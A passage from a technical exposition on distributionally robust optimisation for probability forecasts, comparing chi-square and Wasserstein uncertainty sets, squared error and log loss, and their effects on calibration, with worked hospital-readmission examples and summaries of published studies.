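Squared error enters DRO in three ways that are easy to confuse. An analyst may choose it as the loss. A chi-square ball squares whatever loss the analyst chose, including log loss. A Wasserstein ball turns squared error into a penalty on the model's coefficients. These effects can favour different models on the same small dataset.

### Squared error or log loss

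Analysts training a model to output probabilities usually choose between two proper losses, squared error and log loss. Neither requires knowing a patient's true probability, which nobody can observe. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that a sample of cases is enough to estimate a model's squared error accurately.

Squared error and log loss penalise the same mistake differently. Under squared error, the excess over the lowest achievable loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true rates, wherever they lie on the scale. (With more than two possible outcomes, Foster and Hart use the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.) Under log loss, the excess for a given distance grows steeply near 0 and 1. Predicting 40% when the true rate is 50% adds 0.010 to the expected squared error and 0.020 to the expected log loss. Predicting 1%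 when the true rate is 11% also adds 0.010 to the expected squared error, but adds 0.169 to the expected log loss.

Log loss, unlike squared error on a probability, has no upper limit, and this matters more for a worst-case objective. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has infinite log loss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore raises any probability below 0.000001 to that value and lowers any above 0.999999 to that value, which caps the loss at 13.8.

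Even with the cap, one case can make up a large share of the worst-case log loss. Suppose a model gives 999 patients a risk of 10%, and about 100 of them fall ill. It gives one further patient a risk of one in a million, and that patient also falls ill. CVaR at α = 0.01 averages the ten largest losses, which belong to this patient and nine of the others who fell ill. The one patient accounts for 12% of the total under squared error and 40% under log loss. Moving the cap from one in a million to one in a thousand would reduce the log-loss share to 25%, so the worst case depends on a technical setting unrelated to the target population.

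Log loss has an advantage over squared error for rare, serious events. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a model predicts zero, the excess squared error is only one in a million, so training will hardly correct the mistake. Yet a user for whom prevention is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 2,000 will wrongly skip it. For risks of 10% or 30%, such as those in the readmission score, this is a minor concern, and squared error is easier to combine with a worst-case objective because it is bounded.

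### How a chi-square ball squares the losses

In the convention of Duchi and Namkoong, and writing E for the average over the training cases, the weights w in a chi-square ball must satisfy ½E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ. Since the weights average 1, E[(w − 1)²] equals E[w²] − 1, and the condition becomes

E[w²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ.

The first steps are the same as for CVaR and give, for losses ℓ and any number η,

E[wℓ] ≤ η + E[w(ℓ − η)₊].

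For CVaR, the next step used a cap on each weight. The chi-square ball limits only the average squared weight, so the next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

E[wℓ] ≤ η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²].

The two sides are equal if the weights are proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ and η has the value at which these weights average 1 and use up the whole radius. The worst-case loss is therefore

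min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] }.

(If the radius is large enough to put all the weight on the worst case in the data, the minimum is simply the largest loss.)

The square in this formula comes from the choice of ball. In the family of divergences that Duchi and Namkoong use, a ball with power k leads to an objective that raises the excess losses to the exponent k/(k − 1). The exponent is 2 for chi-square, where k = 2, and 3 for k = 1.5. CVaR is the limiting case, with an exponent of 1. If the loss is already a squared error, a chi-square ball penalises something like the fourth power of the gap between prediction and outcome. If it is log loss, squaring turns the confident mistake's loss of 13.8 into about 190.

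To train with this objective, Duchi and Namkoong repeatedly compute the current model's losses, find the worst weights by a quick numerical search, and take a step that reduces the weighted loss.

Transforming a proper loss in this way can make it improper. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) works through a case with a fixed threshold and a true rate of 80%. In the convention for squared error used so far, only losses above 1/8 count. The best report is then about 65%, where a positive outcome has a loss of 1/8. A higher prediction would not reduce the counted loss if the outcome is positive, and would increase it if the outcome is negative. In DRO the threshold η changes with the model, so the numbers will differ, but the analyst still cannot assume that reporting the true source rate minimises the objective.

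### The penalty for uneven losses

With a small radius, the formula becomes simpler. Write each weight as 1 + u, where u averages zero and E[u²] ≤ 2ρ. Then

E[wℓ] = E[ℓ] + E[u(ℓ − E[ℓ])] ≤ E[ℓ] + √(2ρ · Var(ℓ)),

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The two sides are equal when case i has the weight

wᵢ = 1 + √(2ρ) · (ℓᵢ − mean loss) / (standard deviation of the losses).

This works as long as no weight is negative, so the lowest loss cannot be too many standard deviations below the mean. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the result and show that when this condition fails, the formula is too high by at most 2ρ times the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss.

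Suppose four children have predicted readmission risks of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%, and only the last one returns to hospital. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.269. For ρ = 0.05, √(2ρ) is 0.316, so the penalty is 0.316 × 0.269 = 0.085 and the worst-case mean squared error is 0.260. In the worst case, the last child has a weight of 1.55, the other child with a 20% risk 0.84, and the remaining two 0.81 each. The full dual gives the same value, with an optimal η of −0.675. This is below all four losses, so every child keeps a positive weight.

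Applied to the single-number example, the formula shows how the variance penalty relates to a change in the outcome rate. A model that predicts p for everyone has a loss of (1 − p)² for the 20% of cases that are positive and p² for the rest. For p below one half, the standard deviation of these losses is 0.4(1 − 2p). The ball that just reaches a rate of 0.4 has ρ = 0.125 in this convention, so the worst case is

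p² + 0.2(1 − 2p) + 0.5 × 0.4(1 − 2p) = p² + 0.4(1 − 2p),

which is exactly the expected squared error at a rate of 0.4. Penalising the variance of the loss and preparing for a higher outcome rate are the same thing here.

An analyst could also add a variance penalty directly, without an uncertainty set. But the penalty may have several local minima even when the loss is convex, as Duchi and Namkoong show for the loss |θ − x| when x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The worst-case objective avoids this problem because the largest of several weighted averages of convex losses is itself convex.

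Their 2016 paper uses the shrinking radius ρ/n, which covers only sampling error, so the penalty is √(2ρ · Var(ℓ)/n) and resembles a standard error. The radius also determines how much robustness raises the average loss. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* finds that a little robustness substantially reduces the variance of the outcome on new data, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. The effect on the mean is small because the ERM solution minimises the average loss, and the loss curve is flat at its minimum. In the single-number example, raising the prediction from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.0001 to the average squared error and reduces the standard deviation of the losses by 0.008. Raising it to 0.40 adds 0.04 to the average, which is a quarter of the original loss.

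### Moving the inputs penalises the coefficients

A Wasserstein ball moves cases instead of reweighting them. The version in the previous section limits the average distance moved, which is too weak a limit for squared loss on an unbounded scale. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, note that under this limit any loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst case. Suppose one patient in a million is moved by a million times the radius. The average distance moved equals the radius, but the patient's squared error grows with the square of the distance, so it adds a very large amount to the average loss. Moving a smaller fraction of patients proportionally further increases that amount without limit.

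Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, limit the average squared distance instead, and obtain an exact formula for linear regression. Let the prediction be β·x and the residual r = y − β·x. An opponent may move the inputs of each case by some Δ but must leave its outcome alone, and the root mean square of the distances ‖Δ‖ may not exceed ε. After the move, the residual is r − β·Δ. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

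√E[(r − β·Δ)²] ≤ √E[r²] + √E[(β·Δ)²] ≤ RMSE + ε‖β‖,

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the training data. The second step holds because β·Δ is at most ‖β‖ times ‖Δ‖. The opponent can achieve this bound by moving every case along the direction of β, by a distance proportional to its residual and towards a worse prediction. The worst-case squared error is therefore

(RMSE + ε‖β‖)².

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs, each measured in standard deviations, with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.08, so the length of β is 0.1. If the RMSE is 0.40, the average squared error is 0.160, and for ε = 0.2 the worst case is (0.40 + 0.02)² = 0.176. The opponent produces this worst case by increasing the size of every residual by 5%. For a child who returned to hospital after a predicted risk of 20%, the opponent shifts the inputs by 0.4 standard deviations, which lowers the prediction to 16%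 and raises the residual from 0.80 to 0.84. For a child with the same prediction who stayed at home, it shifts the inputs by 0.1 standard deviations in the opposite direction, and the residual goes from −0.20 to −0.21.

If the first model was the least-squares fit, a model that ignores both inputs and predicts the overall rate has an average squared error of 0.170. It has no coefficients for an opponent to exploit, so 0.170 is also its worst-case error. The model with the inputs does better under ERM, but at this radius the one without them does better under the worst-case objective. Models with smaller coefficients lie between these two, and their predictions are closer to the overall rate than the first model's.

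The choice of distance determines how the penalty measures the coefficients. With ordinary straight-line distance, it uses the length of β. If the distance between two patients is the largest difference in any one input, an opponent can move all inputs by the full amount at once, and the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 0.14 in the example. Minimising the squared expression is the same as minimising

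RMSE + ε(|β₁| + |β₂| + …),

and this is the square-root lasso, a method that statisticians use to select a few relevant inputs from many. Like the better-known lasso, it sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The ordinary lasso adds its penalty to the mean squared error instead of the root. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, recall why the root is useful: the best penalty for the ordinary lasso depends on how noisy the data are, which analysts rarely know, while the best penalty for the square-root version does not.

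The link also lets us interpret the size of the lasso's penalty as the distance that inputs may move. Blanchet and colleagues use this to set the penalty without trying out many values. They choose the smallest ball that contains, with a stated confidence, some population for which the true coefficients would be the best fit. The ball's radius shrinks like n^(−1/2), much faster than the radius needed to cover the source population itself. In their tests, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation. The radius accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between hospitals.

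If the outcomes can also move, the penalty uses the vector (−β, 1) instead of β. With straight-line distance, this vector has length √(‖β‖² + 1), which is at least 1 even when every coefficient is zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, moving a 1 to 0.9 makes little sense, so it is natural to keep the outcomes fixed.

A linear model can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, which logistic regression avoids by passing β·x through an S-shaped curve. The exact formula fails for the squared error of logistic regression's probabilities, but the same argument still gives an upper bound. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds one quarter, so the worst case is at most (RMSE + ε‖β‖/4)². Blanchet and colleagues show that logistic regression does have an exact formula under log loss. With a limit of δ on the average distance moved, the worst case is the average log loss plus δ‖β‖. The formula has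 no square because log loss grows only linearly as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The opponent approaches this value by leaving nearly everyone in place and moving a tiny fraction of cases very far out, where the model is confident and wrong, so the resulting population does not resemble that of any hospital.

### One dataset, three preferred models

To apply the Wasserstein formula to the disease example, we code age as 0 for the younger half and 1 for the older half, and allow it to move to any value. Three simple models, the first of which predicts the true rates, then have the following squared errors.

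| Prediction | Average | Chi-square worst case, ρ = 0.05 | Wasserstein worst case, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for younger, 40% for older | **0.200** | 0.259 | 0.218 |
| 30% for everyone | 0.210 | 0.268 | **0.210** |
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | **0.250** | 0.250 |

The average loss penalises poor fit, so the correct rates score best. The worst case over the Wasserstein ball also penalises sensitivity to inputs. The correct rates depend on age with a coefficient of 0.2, and at this radius the penalty for that dependence exceeds the improvement in fit. The worst case over the chi-square ball penalises uneven losses. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so it incurs no such penalty and beats the correct rates, although it contains no information. None of the three models is the best possible for the chi-square objective, but the best pair of predictions would also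 be closer to 50% than the true rates are.

The two balls also treat individual cases differently. The chi-square ball gives extra weight to cases with high losses. The Wasserstein formula depends on the data only through the RMSE, which falls exactly when the ordinary average squared error falls, so cases keep the same relative weights as in ERM.

### Bad predictions and bad luck

The correct model in the table has a chi-square penalty of 0.059, although no model that uses only age could predict better. The penalty comes from the variance of the losses, 0.0352. Differences in expected loss between the age groups contribute 0.0016 of this variance. The other 0.0336, or 95%, comes from chance within each group, since some younger people fall ill and most do not. A younger person who falls ill has a loss of 0.64 and a weight of 1.74.

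The weight would be the same if that person had shown clear symptoms and the model had failed to use them. The extra weight would then be useful, because a better model could reduce the loss. The objective sets the weight only by the size of the loss, so a badly predicted case and an unpredictable one with the same loss get the same weight.

How much this matters depends on the noise in the data. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong fit a straight-line model to data in which one input has a stronger effect in about 5% of cases. They set the noise very low, so a large loss nearly always means that the model is wrong for that case. DRO reduced the loss at the 90th percentile and raised the average loss only slightly. Medical outcomes are much noisier. Among children whose best available prediction is 20%, one in five will have a large squared error even under a perfect model.

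The covariate-shift method of Duchi and colleagues removes most of this problem, because it averages out chance before taking the worst case. In the disease example, this lowers the chi-square penalty from 0.059 to 0.013. The remaining penalty still comes from chance, because older people are harder to predict. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) states the general condition that plain DRO makes sense when all the distributions in the set are of comparable difficulty.

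### Mislabelled cases and outliers

Data errors cause a related problem. If the fourth child in the earlier example never returned to hospital but a clerk ticked the wrong box, the correct losses are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, with a worst case of 0.030. The clerk's error raises the worst case to 0.260, and the chi-square ball gives the faulty record the largest weight.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this on COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with ERM, CVaR and a chi-square ball. Both forms of DRO had lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining data, DRO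 performed well and was stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM performed almost as well as before, but both forms of DRO performed much worse and became unstable again.

The flipped labels are good evidence that mislabelling harms DRO more than ERM. The removal step is harder to interpret. Models on this dataset are right only about 69% of the time, so many of the 1,000 removed cases were probably accurate records of people who did something unlikely. Removing them would help DRO for the reason given in the previous subsection, even if the original data contained no errors.

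Zhai and colleagues propose a remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation). They assume that a small fraction of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution, and minimise the worst-case loss after removing that fraction in whichever way makes this loss lowest. Each training step sorts the losses in a batch, discards the highest ones up to the chosen fraction, and applies the usual dual to the rest. DORO therefore removes suspected bad cases from the source, whereas a contamination set adds arbitrary bad cases to the target.

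They tested it on COMPAS, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs of faces) and CivilComments (identifying toxic online comments). Accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, was as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

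DORO improved on the corresponding form of DRO every time, though some gains, such as that for chi-square on CelebA, are well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, it cut the standard deviation of the chi-square model's average accuracy across passes through the data from 8.9 percentage points to 1.6. But Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose among the trained models. They tried several ways of choosing without such labels and found none satisfactory, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for unknown groups. They also measured only accuracy, so the results do not show whether discarding cases improves the predicted probabilities.

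Their theory suggests that chi-square balls are more sensitive to outliers than CVaR is. For a bounded loss such as squared error on probabilities, the unavoidable error from contamination is roughly proportional to the contaminated fraction for CVaR, but to its square root for chi-square. Cutting the fraction from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the error about a hundredfold for CVaR but only tenfold for chi-square. This fits the dual, in which CVaR sums the excess losses and chi-square squares them before summing.

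Outliers and members of a small group that the model serves badly both have high losses, so DORO cannot distinguish between them. In the example with four children, discarding the worst quarter of the data removes the only child who returned to hospital, which is the case that matters most if the record is correct. On CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could remove the whole group. Zhai and colleagues got the best results there by discarding 0.5%, and accuracy in the worst group fell when they discarded too much.

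Later work tries to avoid relying on the loss alone. In their 2025 paper on contaminated data, Li and colleagues argue that errors in the training data and shifts after training need separate treatment, and that some earlier methods conflate them by enlarging the uncertainty set to cover both. They keep a Wasserstein ball for the shift, and guard against errors by using a robust estimate wherever the algorithm needs an average of the inputs. The error in the worst-case loss then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the fraction of corrupt data. This guarantee requires a loss that grows no faster than linearly, a condition met by log loss in logistic regression but not by squared error in linear regression. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the uncertainty set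 by limiting how far the expected loss of any feasible decision may differ from its value in a reference distribution. They list data with outliers among the settings their framework covers.

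## What the minimax solution does to calibration

In the single-number example, where the outcome rate in deployment can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, ERM and DRO have the following expected squared errors.

| Outcome rate in deployment | ERM (predicts 0.2) | DRO (predicts 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

DRO has the smaller worst-case loss, but it is calibrated only if the rate is 0.4, the highest in the set. If the rate is 0.1, DRO overstates the risk by 0.3, whereas the ERM prediction is never off by more than 0.2. Predicting 0.25 would minimise both the worst-case error in the probability and the worst-case regret.

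If the set contained a rate of 0.5, DRO would predict 0.5, whatever the rate in the training data.

### Why DRO fits the least predictable population

In the DRO game, the modeller moves first and the opponent, usually called nature, replies. If nature instead commits to a population first, the modeller replies with the best predictor for it, and the loss is the generalised entropy of that population. Nature therefore picks the population with the highest entropy, which is called the least favourable distribution.

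The worst-case loss of DRO is at least as high as this maximum entropy, because in DRO the adversary moves second, which is never a disadvantage. The two are equal if the set of distributions is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the model can output any probabilities, and some technical conditions hold. The best predictor for the least favourable distribution is then a DRO solution.

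A graph shows this for squared error. For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss p² + q(1 − 2p) is a straight line in the outcome rate q. The line touches the entropy curve q(1 − q) at q = p and lies above it elsewhere by (p − q)², the calibration error. Choosing a prediction therefore means choosing a tangent to the curve, and DRO minimises the tangent's highest value over the set. At q = 0.4 the curve has a height of 0.24, and no tangent can pass below it. The tangent at 0.4 slopes upwards, so its highest value between 0.1 and 0.4 is also 0.24, and no other prediction can do better.

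Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove the general result, which they summarise as "maximum entropy is robust Bayes". The result for log loss had been in the literature for over 20 years, and they extend it to other losses. Their short proof for log loss applies to a moment set. Suppose a child can have zero, one or two readmissions, and the analyst knows only that the average is 4/7. If a forecast gives these outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, its base-2 log losses are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81, so each readmission adds exactly 1. The expected loss in every population in the set is therefore 0.81 plus the average number of readmissions, or 1.38.

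One of those populations has exactly these proportions. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.38 there, so its worst case is higher. No population in the set has an entropy above 1.38, because forecasting these proportions gives an expected loss of 1.38 in all of them. Grünwald and Dawid call such a forecast an equaliser rule. They take no position on whether anyone should prepare for the worst case, and note that minimax methods have their own problems.

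The set has to be convex because the least favourable distribution may be a mixture. Take two hospitals with outcome rates of 0.1 and 0.7 and a model without inputs. The second hospital has the higher entropy, 0.21, but predicting 0.7 would give an expected squared error of 0.45 at the first. The DRO prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 at both. This is the correct rate for a population with a third of its patients from the first hospital and two thirds from the second, but it is 0.4 too high for the first hospital and 0.2 too low for the second. As in group DRO, adding the mixtures to the set does not change the worst-case loss of any model.

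Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, give the version with inputs. The least favourable distribution Q\* is now the one with the highest average entropy after the model has seen the inputs, and the DRO solution is

f\*(x) = Q\*(Y = 1 | X = x),

provided that Q\* gives every input a positive probability. This predictor is calibrated in Q\* by construction. If the model is restricted, for example to a straight line, even that is no longer certain.

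If each kind of patient has a separate range of possible rates, DRO predicts the point in the range closest to 50%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* contains this rule as a special case. Its method builds the range around the share of positive outcomes among similar training cases and widens it when there are few of them. If that share is 20%, one setting of the method gives an upper limit of 40% with the equivalent of 20 similar cases and 26% with the equivalent of 200. DRO would predict these upper limits, so its probabilities are closer to 50% where data are sparse.

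### Calibration in the other populations

Verma and colleagues ask how badly calibrated the DRO solution can be in the rest of the set. Let V be the entropy of the least favourable distribution, which is also the worst-case loss. In any population Q in the set, calibration error and refinement add up to at most V. The refinement cannot be lower than H(Q), the lowest loss that any predictor with the same inputs could reach in Q. Hence

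calibration error in Q ≤ V − H(Q).

In the single-number example, V is 0.24. At a rate of 0.1, H is 0.09, so the bound is 0.15. The actual calibration error is 0.3², or 0.09. At a rate of 0.3, the bound is 0.03 and the actual error is 0.01.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the same DRO score corresponds to different risks in different populations. A score of 40% corresponds to a risk of 40% at one hospital and 10% at another, and a doctor cannot tell from the score which risk applies. They also describe a "fundamental calibration-refinement trade-off", in which greater calibration error offsets the benefit where the predictions separate cases well.

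These results limit how large miscalibration can be but do not show that there is any, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no informative lower bound. The trade-off is exact only if the DRO solution is an equaliser. The expected loss is then V in every population, so calibration error and refinement must add up to V, and an increase in one means an equal decrease in the other. This happens in the single-number example once the set includes 0.5. The loss is then 0.25 at every rate, and the bound equals the actual calibration error. When the DRO solution is not an equaliser, a population can have both low refinement and low calibration error.

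For analysts who want to limit miscalibration, Verma and colleagues recommend a divergence under which a small ball contains only populations with similar entropies. They require the difference in entropy to be at most a constant times the divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not have this property for log loss, although they say it does. Moving an outcome rate from 0.2 to 0.21 changes the Shannon entropy by about 44 times the divergence, and moving it to 0.201 changes it by about 440 times, so no constant is large enough. Keeping the ball small still makes sense, because if all the rates in it are close together, a prediction that is right for one of them is nearly right for all. But a ball that small excludes most of the shifts that make prediction at a new hospital difficult.

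### Which decisions the guarantee covers

The worst-case guarantee also holds for users whose losses are consistent with the training loss. Verma and colleagues call a user's loss consistent if the population with the highest entropy under the training loss is also the one where the user's lowest achievable loss is highest.

The hospital from the first section, where a follow-up visit costs one unit and prevents a readmission that would cost four, meets this condition. Its lowest achievable cost per patient is 4q for rates q below 25% and 1 for all higher rates, including 40%, so the maximum is 1. With the DRO prediction of 40%, the hospital provides the visits and spends 1 per patient whatever the rate. With the ERM prediction of 20%, it would skip them and lose up to 1.6 per patient.

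Now suppose treatment does three units of harm to a healthy patient through side effects and none to an ill patient, while leaving an ill patient untreated does five. Treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 37.5%, so a doctor who trusts the DRO prediction of 40% treats everyone. If the actual rate is 10%, this does an average of 2.7 units of harm per patient. The ERM prediction recommends treating no one, which would do an average of 0.5 units at that rate and at most 2.0 anywhere in the set. The lowest achievable average harm is greatest at a rate of 37.5%, so the condition fails, and ERM gives the better worst case.

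Fröhlich and Williamson found the same dependence on costs in real data. They trained logistic models to predict whether a person has a job from US census survey data, with the 50 states as groups, and measured the average cost of the resulting decisions in the worst state. They trained some group DRO models with log loss and others with a loss adapted to particular costs. When a false positive cost nine times as much as a false negative, the worst-state cost on test data was 0.058 for DRO with the matching loss, 0.063 for DRO with log loss, and 0.071 for ERM. DRO with a loss adapted to the opposite costs did worst, at 0.078. With the costs reversed, the ranking was the same but the gaps were smaller, with worst-state costs of 0.046, 0.048, 0.049 and 0.049. Fröhlich and Williamson offer these experiments only as illustrations of what can happen.

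The probabilities that DRO learns depend on which proper loss is used, because the loss determines which population is least favourable. With enough data and a flexible model, ERM instead learns the true probabilities under any strictly proper loss, such as squared error or log loss.

### Covariate shift: one answer is right everywhere

If the uncertainty set allows only covariate shift and the model is flexible enough, the true conditional probability is the best predictor in every population in the set, and therefore also the minimax solution. ERM learns it too, given enough training data covering all the inputs, so the two methods agree in the limit and both are calibrated throughout the set.

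The disease example, with rates of 20% for the younger half and 40% for the older half, shows how far the bound of Verma and colleagues can be from the true calibration error. If the set contains every mix of ages, the least favourable population consists only of older people and has an entropy of 0.24. A population of only younger people has an entropy of 0.16, so the bound allows a calibration error of 0.08. The model that predicts 20% for younger people and 40% for older people has no calibration error on that population or any other mix of ages.

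However, ERM and DRO can still give different predictions. The least favourable population contains no younger people, so the worst-case loss only weakly constrains the predictions for them. A model that predicts 45% for the younger half has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.25² = 0.2225 in that half. This is still below 0.24, so its worst-case loss is no higher than that of the correct model. The condition that every input has positive probability in Q\* rules this out. With conditional value at risk applied to the inputs alone and α = 0.8, older people can make up at most 62.5% of the population, so it always includes younger people, and 20% is the only optimal prediction for them.

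More often, the set includes more than the actual shift, because the usual reweighting sets also allow conditional shift. For α = 0.5, such a set allows weights of up to 2. One allowed reweighting gives ill younger people a weight of 2, healthy younger people 0.5, ill older people 1.5 and healthy older people 1. Half of each age group is then ill. No population has a higher entropy under squared error, so DRO predicts 50% for everyone. For α = 0.8, it predicts 33% for younger people and 40% for older people.

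If only the age mix changes after deployment, ERM is calibrated in every target population. DRO with α = 0.5 overstates the risk by 30 percentage points for younger people and 10 for older people, and more training data would not correct this. The model is flexible enough and the optimisation is exact, so the miscalibration comes entirely from the choice of uncertainty set.

### Conditional shift: one answer cannot be right everywhere

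Under conditional shift, no single predictor can match the true probabilities in every population. Calibration is a slightly weaker requirement. Suppose the original source, hospital A, has rates of 20% and 40% in younger and older patients, while hospital B has rates of 10% and 50%, and each hospital has equal numbers of both groups. Predicting 30% for everyone is calibrated at both hospitals, because the overall rate is 30% at each, but it does not distinguish between patients. A predictor that gives the two age groups different probabilities can be calibrated at no more than one of the hospitals.

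If the overall outcome rates differ too, no predictor can be calibrated at both hospitals, not even the uninformative one. A calibrated predictor's average prediction must equal the overall outcome rate. With the same mix of patients at both hospitals, a given predictor has the same average prediction at both, so it cannot match both rates.

DRO chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, even when another predictor is calibrated at both hospitals. Predicting 30% for everyone is calibrated at both and has an expected squared error of 0.21 at each. Predicting 20% and 40% has an error of 0.20 at A and 0.18 at B, so its worst case is lower. No predictor has a lower worst case, because no mixture of the two hospitals has an entropy above A's 0.20. DRO therefore returns the model for A, and adding more patients from B to the training data would not change its predictions. The model's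 calibration error at B is 0.01, below the bound of 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study a version of group DRO designed for conditional shift. (Cross-entropy is another name for log loss.) The analyst has labelled data from several source hospitals, and inputs without outcomes from the target. The inputs show the target's mix of patients, but they cannot reveal the probability of the outcome given the inputs. The uncertainty set therefore keeps the target's mix of inputs fixed and contains every mixture

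γ₁P₁(Y | X) + γ₂P₂(Y | X) + …

of the conditional probabilities in the sources, with nonnegative weights γ that sum to 1 and are the same for every patient.

Ordinary group DRO mixes whole hospitals, including their patient populations, so it can return a different model from conditional group DRO. Suppose 90% of the patients at B are older. B's entropy is then 0.234, the highest of any mixture, and group DRO returns the model for B, with predictions of 10% and 50%. If half of the target's patients are young, conditional group DRO returns the model for A instead, because A's conditional probabilities are the hardest for the target's mix of patients.

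Neither answer is guaranteed to be calibrated in the target. The maximum-entropy result implies that a sufficiently flexible conditional group DRO model is calibrated when the target's conditional probabilities follow the least favourable mixture, but the unlabelled patients provide no evidence that they do. Those probabilities might not match any mixture of the sources. For example, a target with a rate of 30% at all ages lies outside the set built from A and B.

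In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. The worst-case log loss of ERM depended on this share, while that of both forms of group DRO was stable. Conditional group DRO had the lowest worst-case loss throughout, which is expected because it minimises that loss. This ranking does not show how well calibrated each method is in a particular target.

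Guo and colleagues also find that the estimated coefficients can behave irregularly from sample to sample. The usual confidence intervals then fail, so they construct valid ones. One cause is that the sources have nearly the same conditional probabilities, which makes the weights hard to estimate. This should matter little for the predictions, because any weights then give similar probabilities. Another cause is that one source receives all the weight, as hospital A does in the example.

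### Forecasting a range

If no single probability is right at both hospitals, a forecaster can report a range instead. The range would be 10% to 20% for younger patients and 40% to 50% for older patients. Fröhlich and Williamson develop an insurance-based notion of calibration for such forecasts. The user takes the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the range. The forecaster then insures the user against the resulting loss, at a price equal to that worst-case expected loss. The forecast is calibrated if the price exactly covers the expected loss in the worst population. If the price is higher than necessary, Fröhlich and Williamson call the forecast sub-calibrated, which they regard as an error on the safe side.

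Under this definition too, the forecast that does best in the worst case need not be calibrated. With squared error as the loss, the DRO predictions of 20% for younger patients and 40% for older ones imply prices of 0.16 and 0.24. At hospital B, the expected loss for an older patient is 0.1² + 0.25 = 0.26, so the insurer loses money on that group. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that such underpricing can occur across all patients as well as within a group.

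The forecast that reports the full ranges avoids this. A cautious user acts on 20% for younger patients and 50% for older ones, and the prices are 0.16 and 0.25, which cover the losses at both hospitals. But the average loss at A is now 0.205, so the worst case is slightly worse than DRO's 0.20. Fröhlich and Williamson show that reporting the whole set of conditional probabilities is calibrated for every loss, and that no other calibrated forecast with the same information has a lower price. Any narrower range gives some users a price too low to cover their losses.

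Their experiment on the survey data used 50 logistic regressions, one for each state, and reported all 50 predictions as the range. The range nearly always covered the losses, while the single forecasts from both ERM and DRO were sometimes far too optimistic. But the range's caution could make decisions worse. When a false negative was weighted a little over twice as heavily as a false positive, decisions based on the range had a worst-state loss of 0.127, compared with 0.105 for DRO with a matching loss.

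This kind of calibration concerns the size of the expected loss, not whether 30 in 100 patients with a score of 30% return to hospital. The worst-case expected loss over a range from 0% to 100% is always high enough, but such a range tells the user nothing. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, also object that the analysis covers only users who prepare for the worst case, when others might average over the range. They show that when it is unknown how users will resolve the range, no scoring rule can reliably reward a forecaster for reporting it honestly. They propose that the user announce a set of possible rules for resolving the range, with a probability for each, and draw one at random for scoring.

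### How a Wasserstein ball moderates probabilities

The reweighting sets pull predictions towards 50%, the point of highest entropy. A Wasserstein ball that moves only the inputs pulls them somewhere else. Under log loss, its worst case is the average loss plus the radius δ times the size of the coefficients, as the previous section described. In the disease example, with age coded as 0 or 1, a logistic model has an intercept and one positive coefficient, β. At the minimum, the derivatives of the objective must be zero:

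- for the intercept, ½(p_young − 0.2) + ½(p_old − 0.4) = 0;
- for β, ½(p_old − 0.4) + δ = 0.

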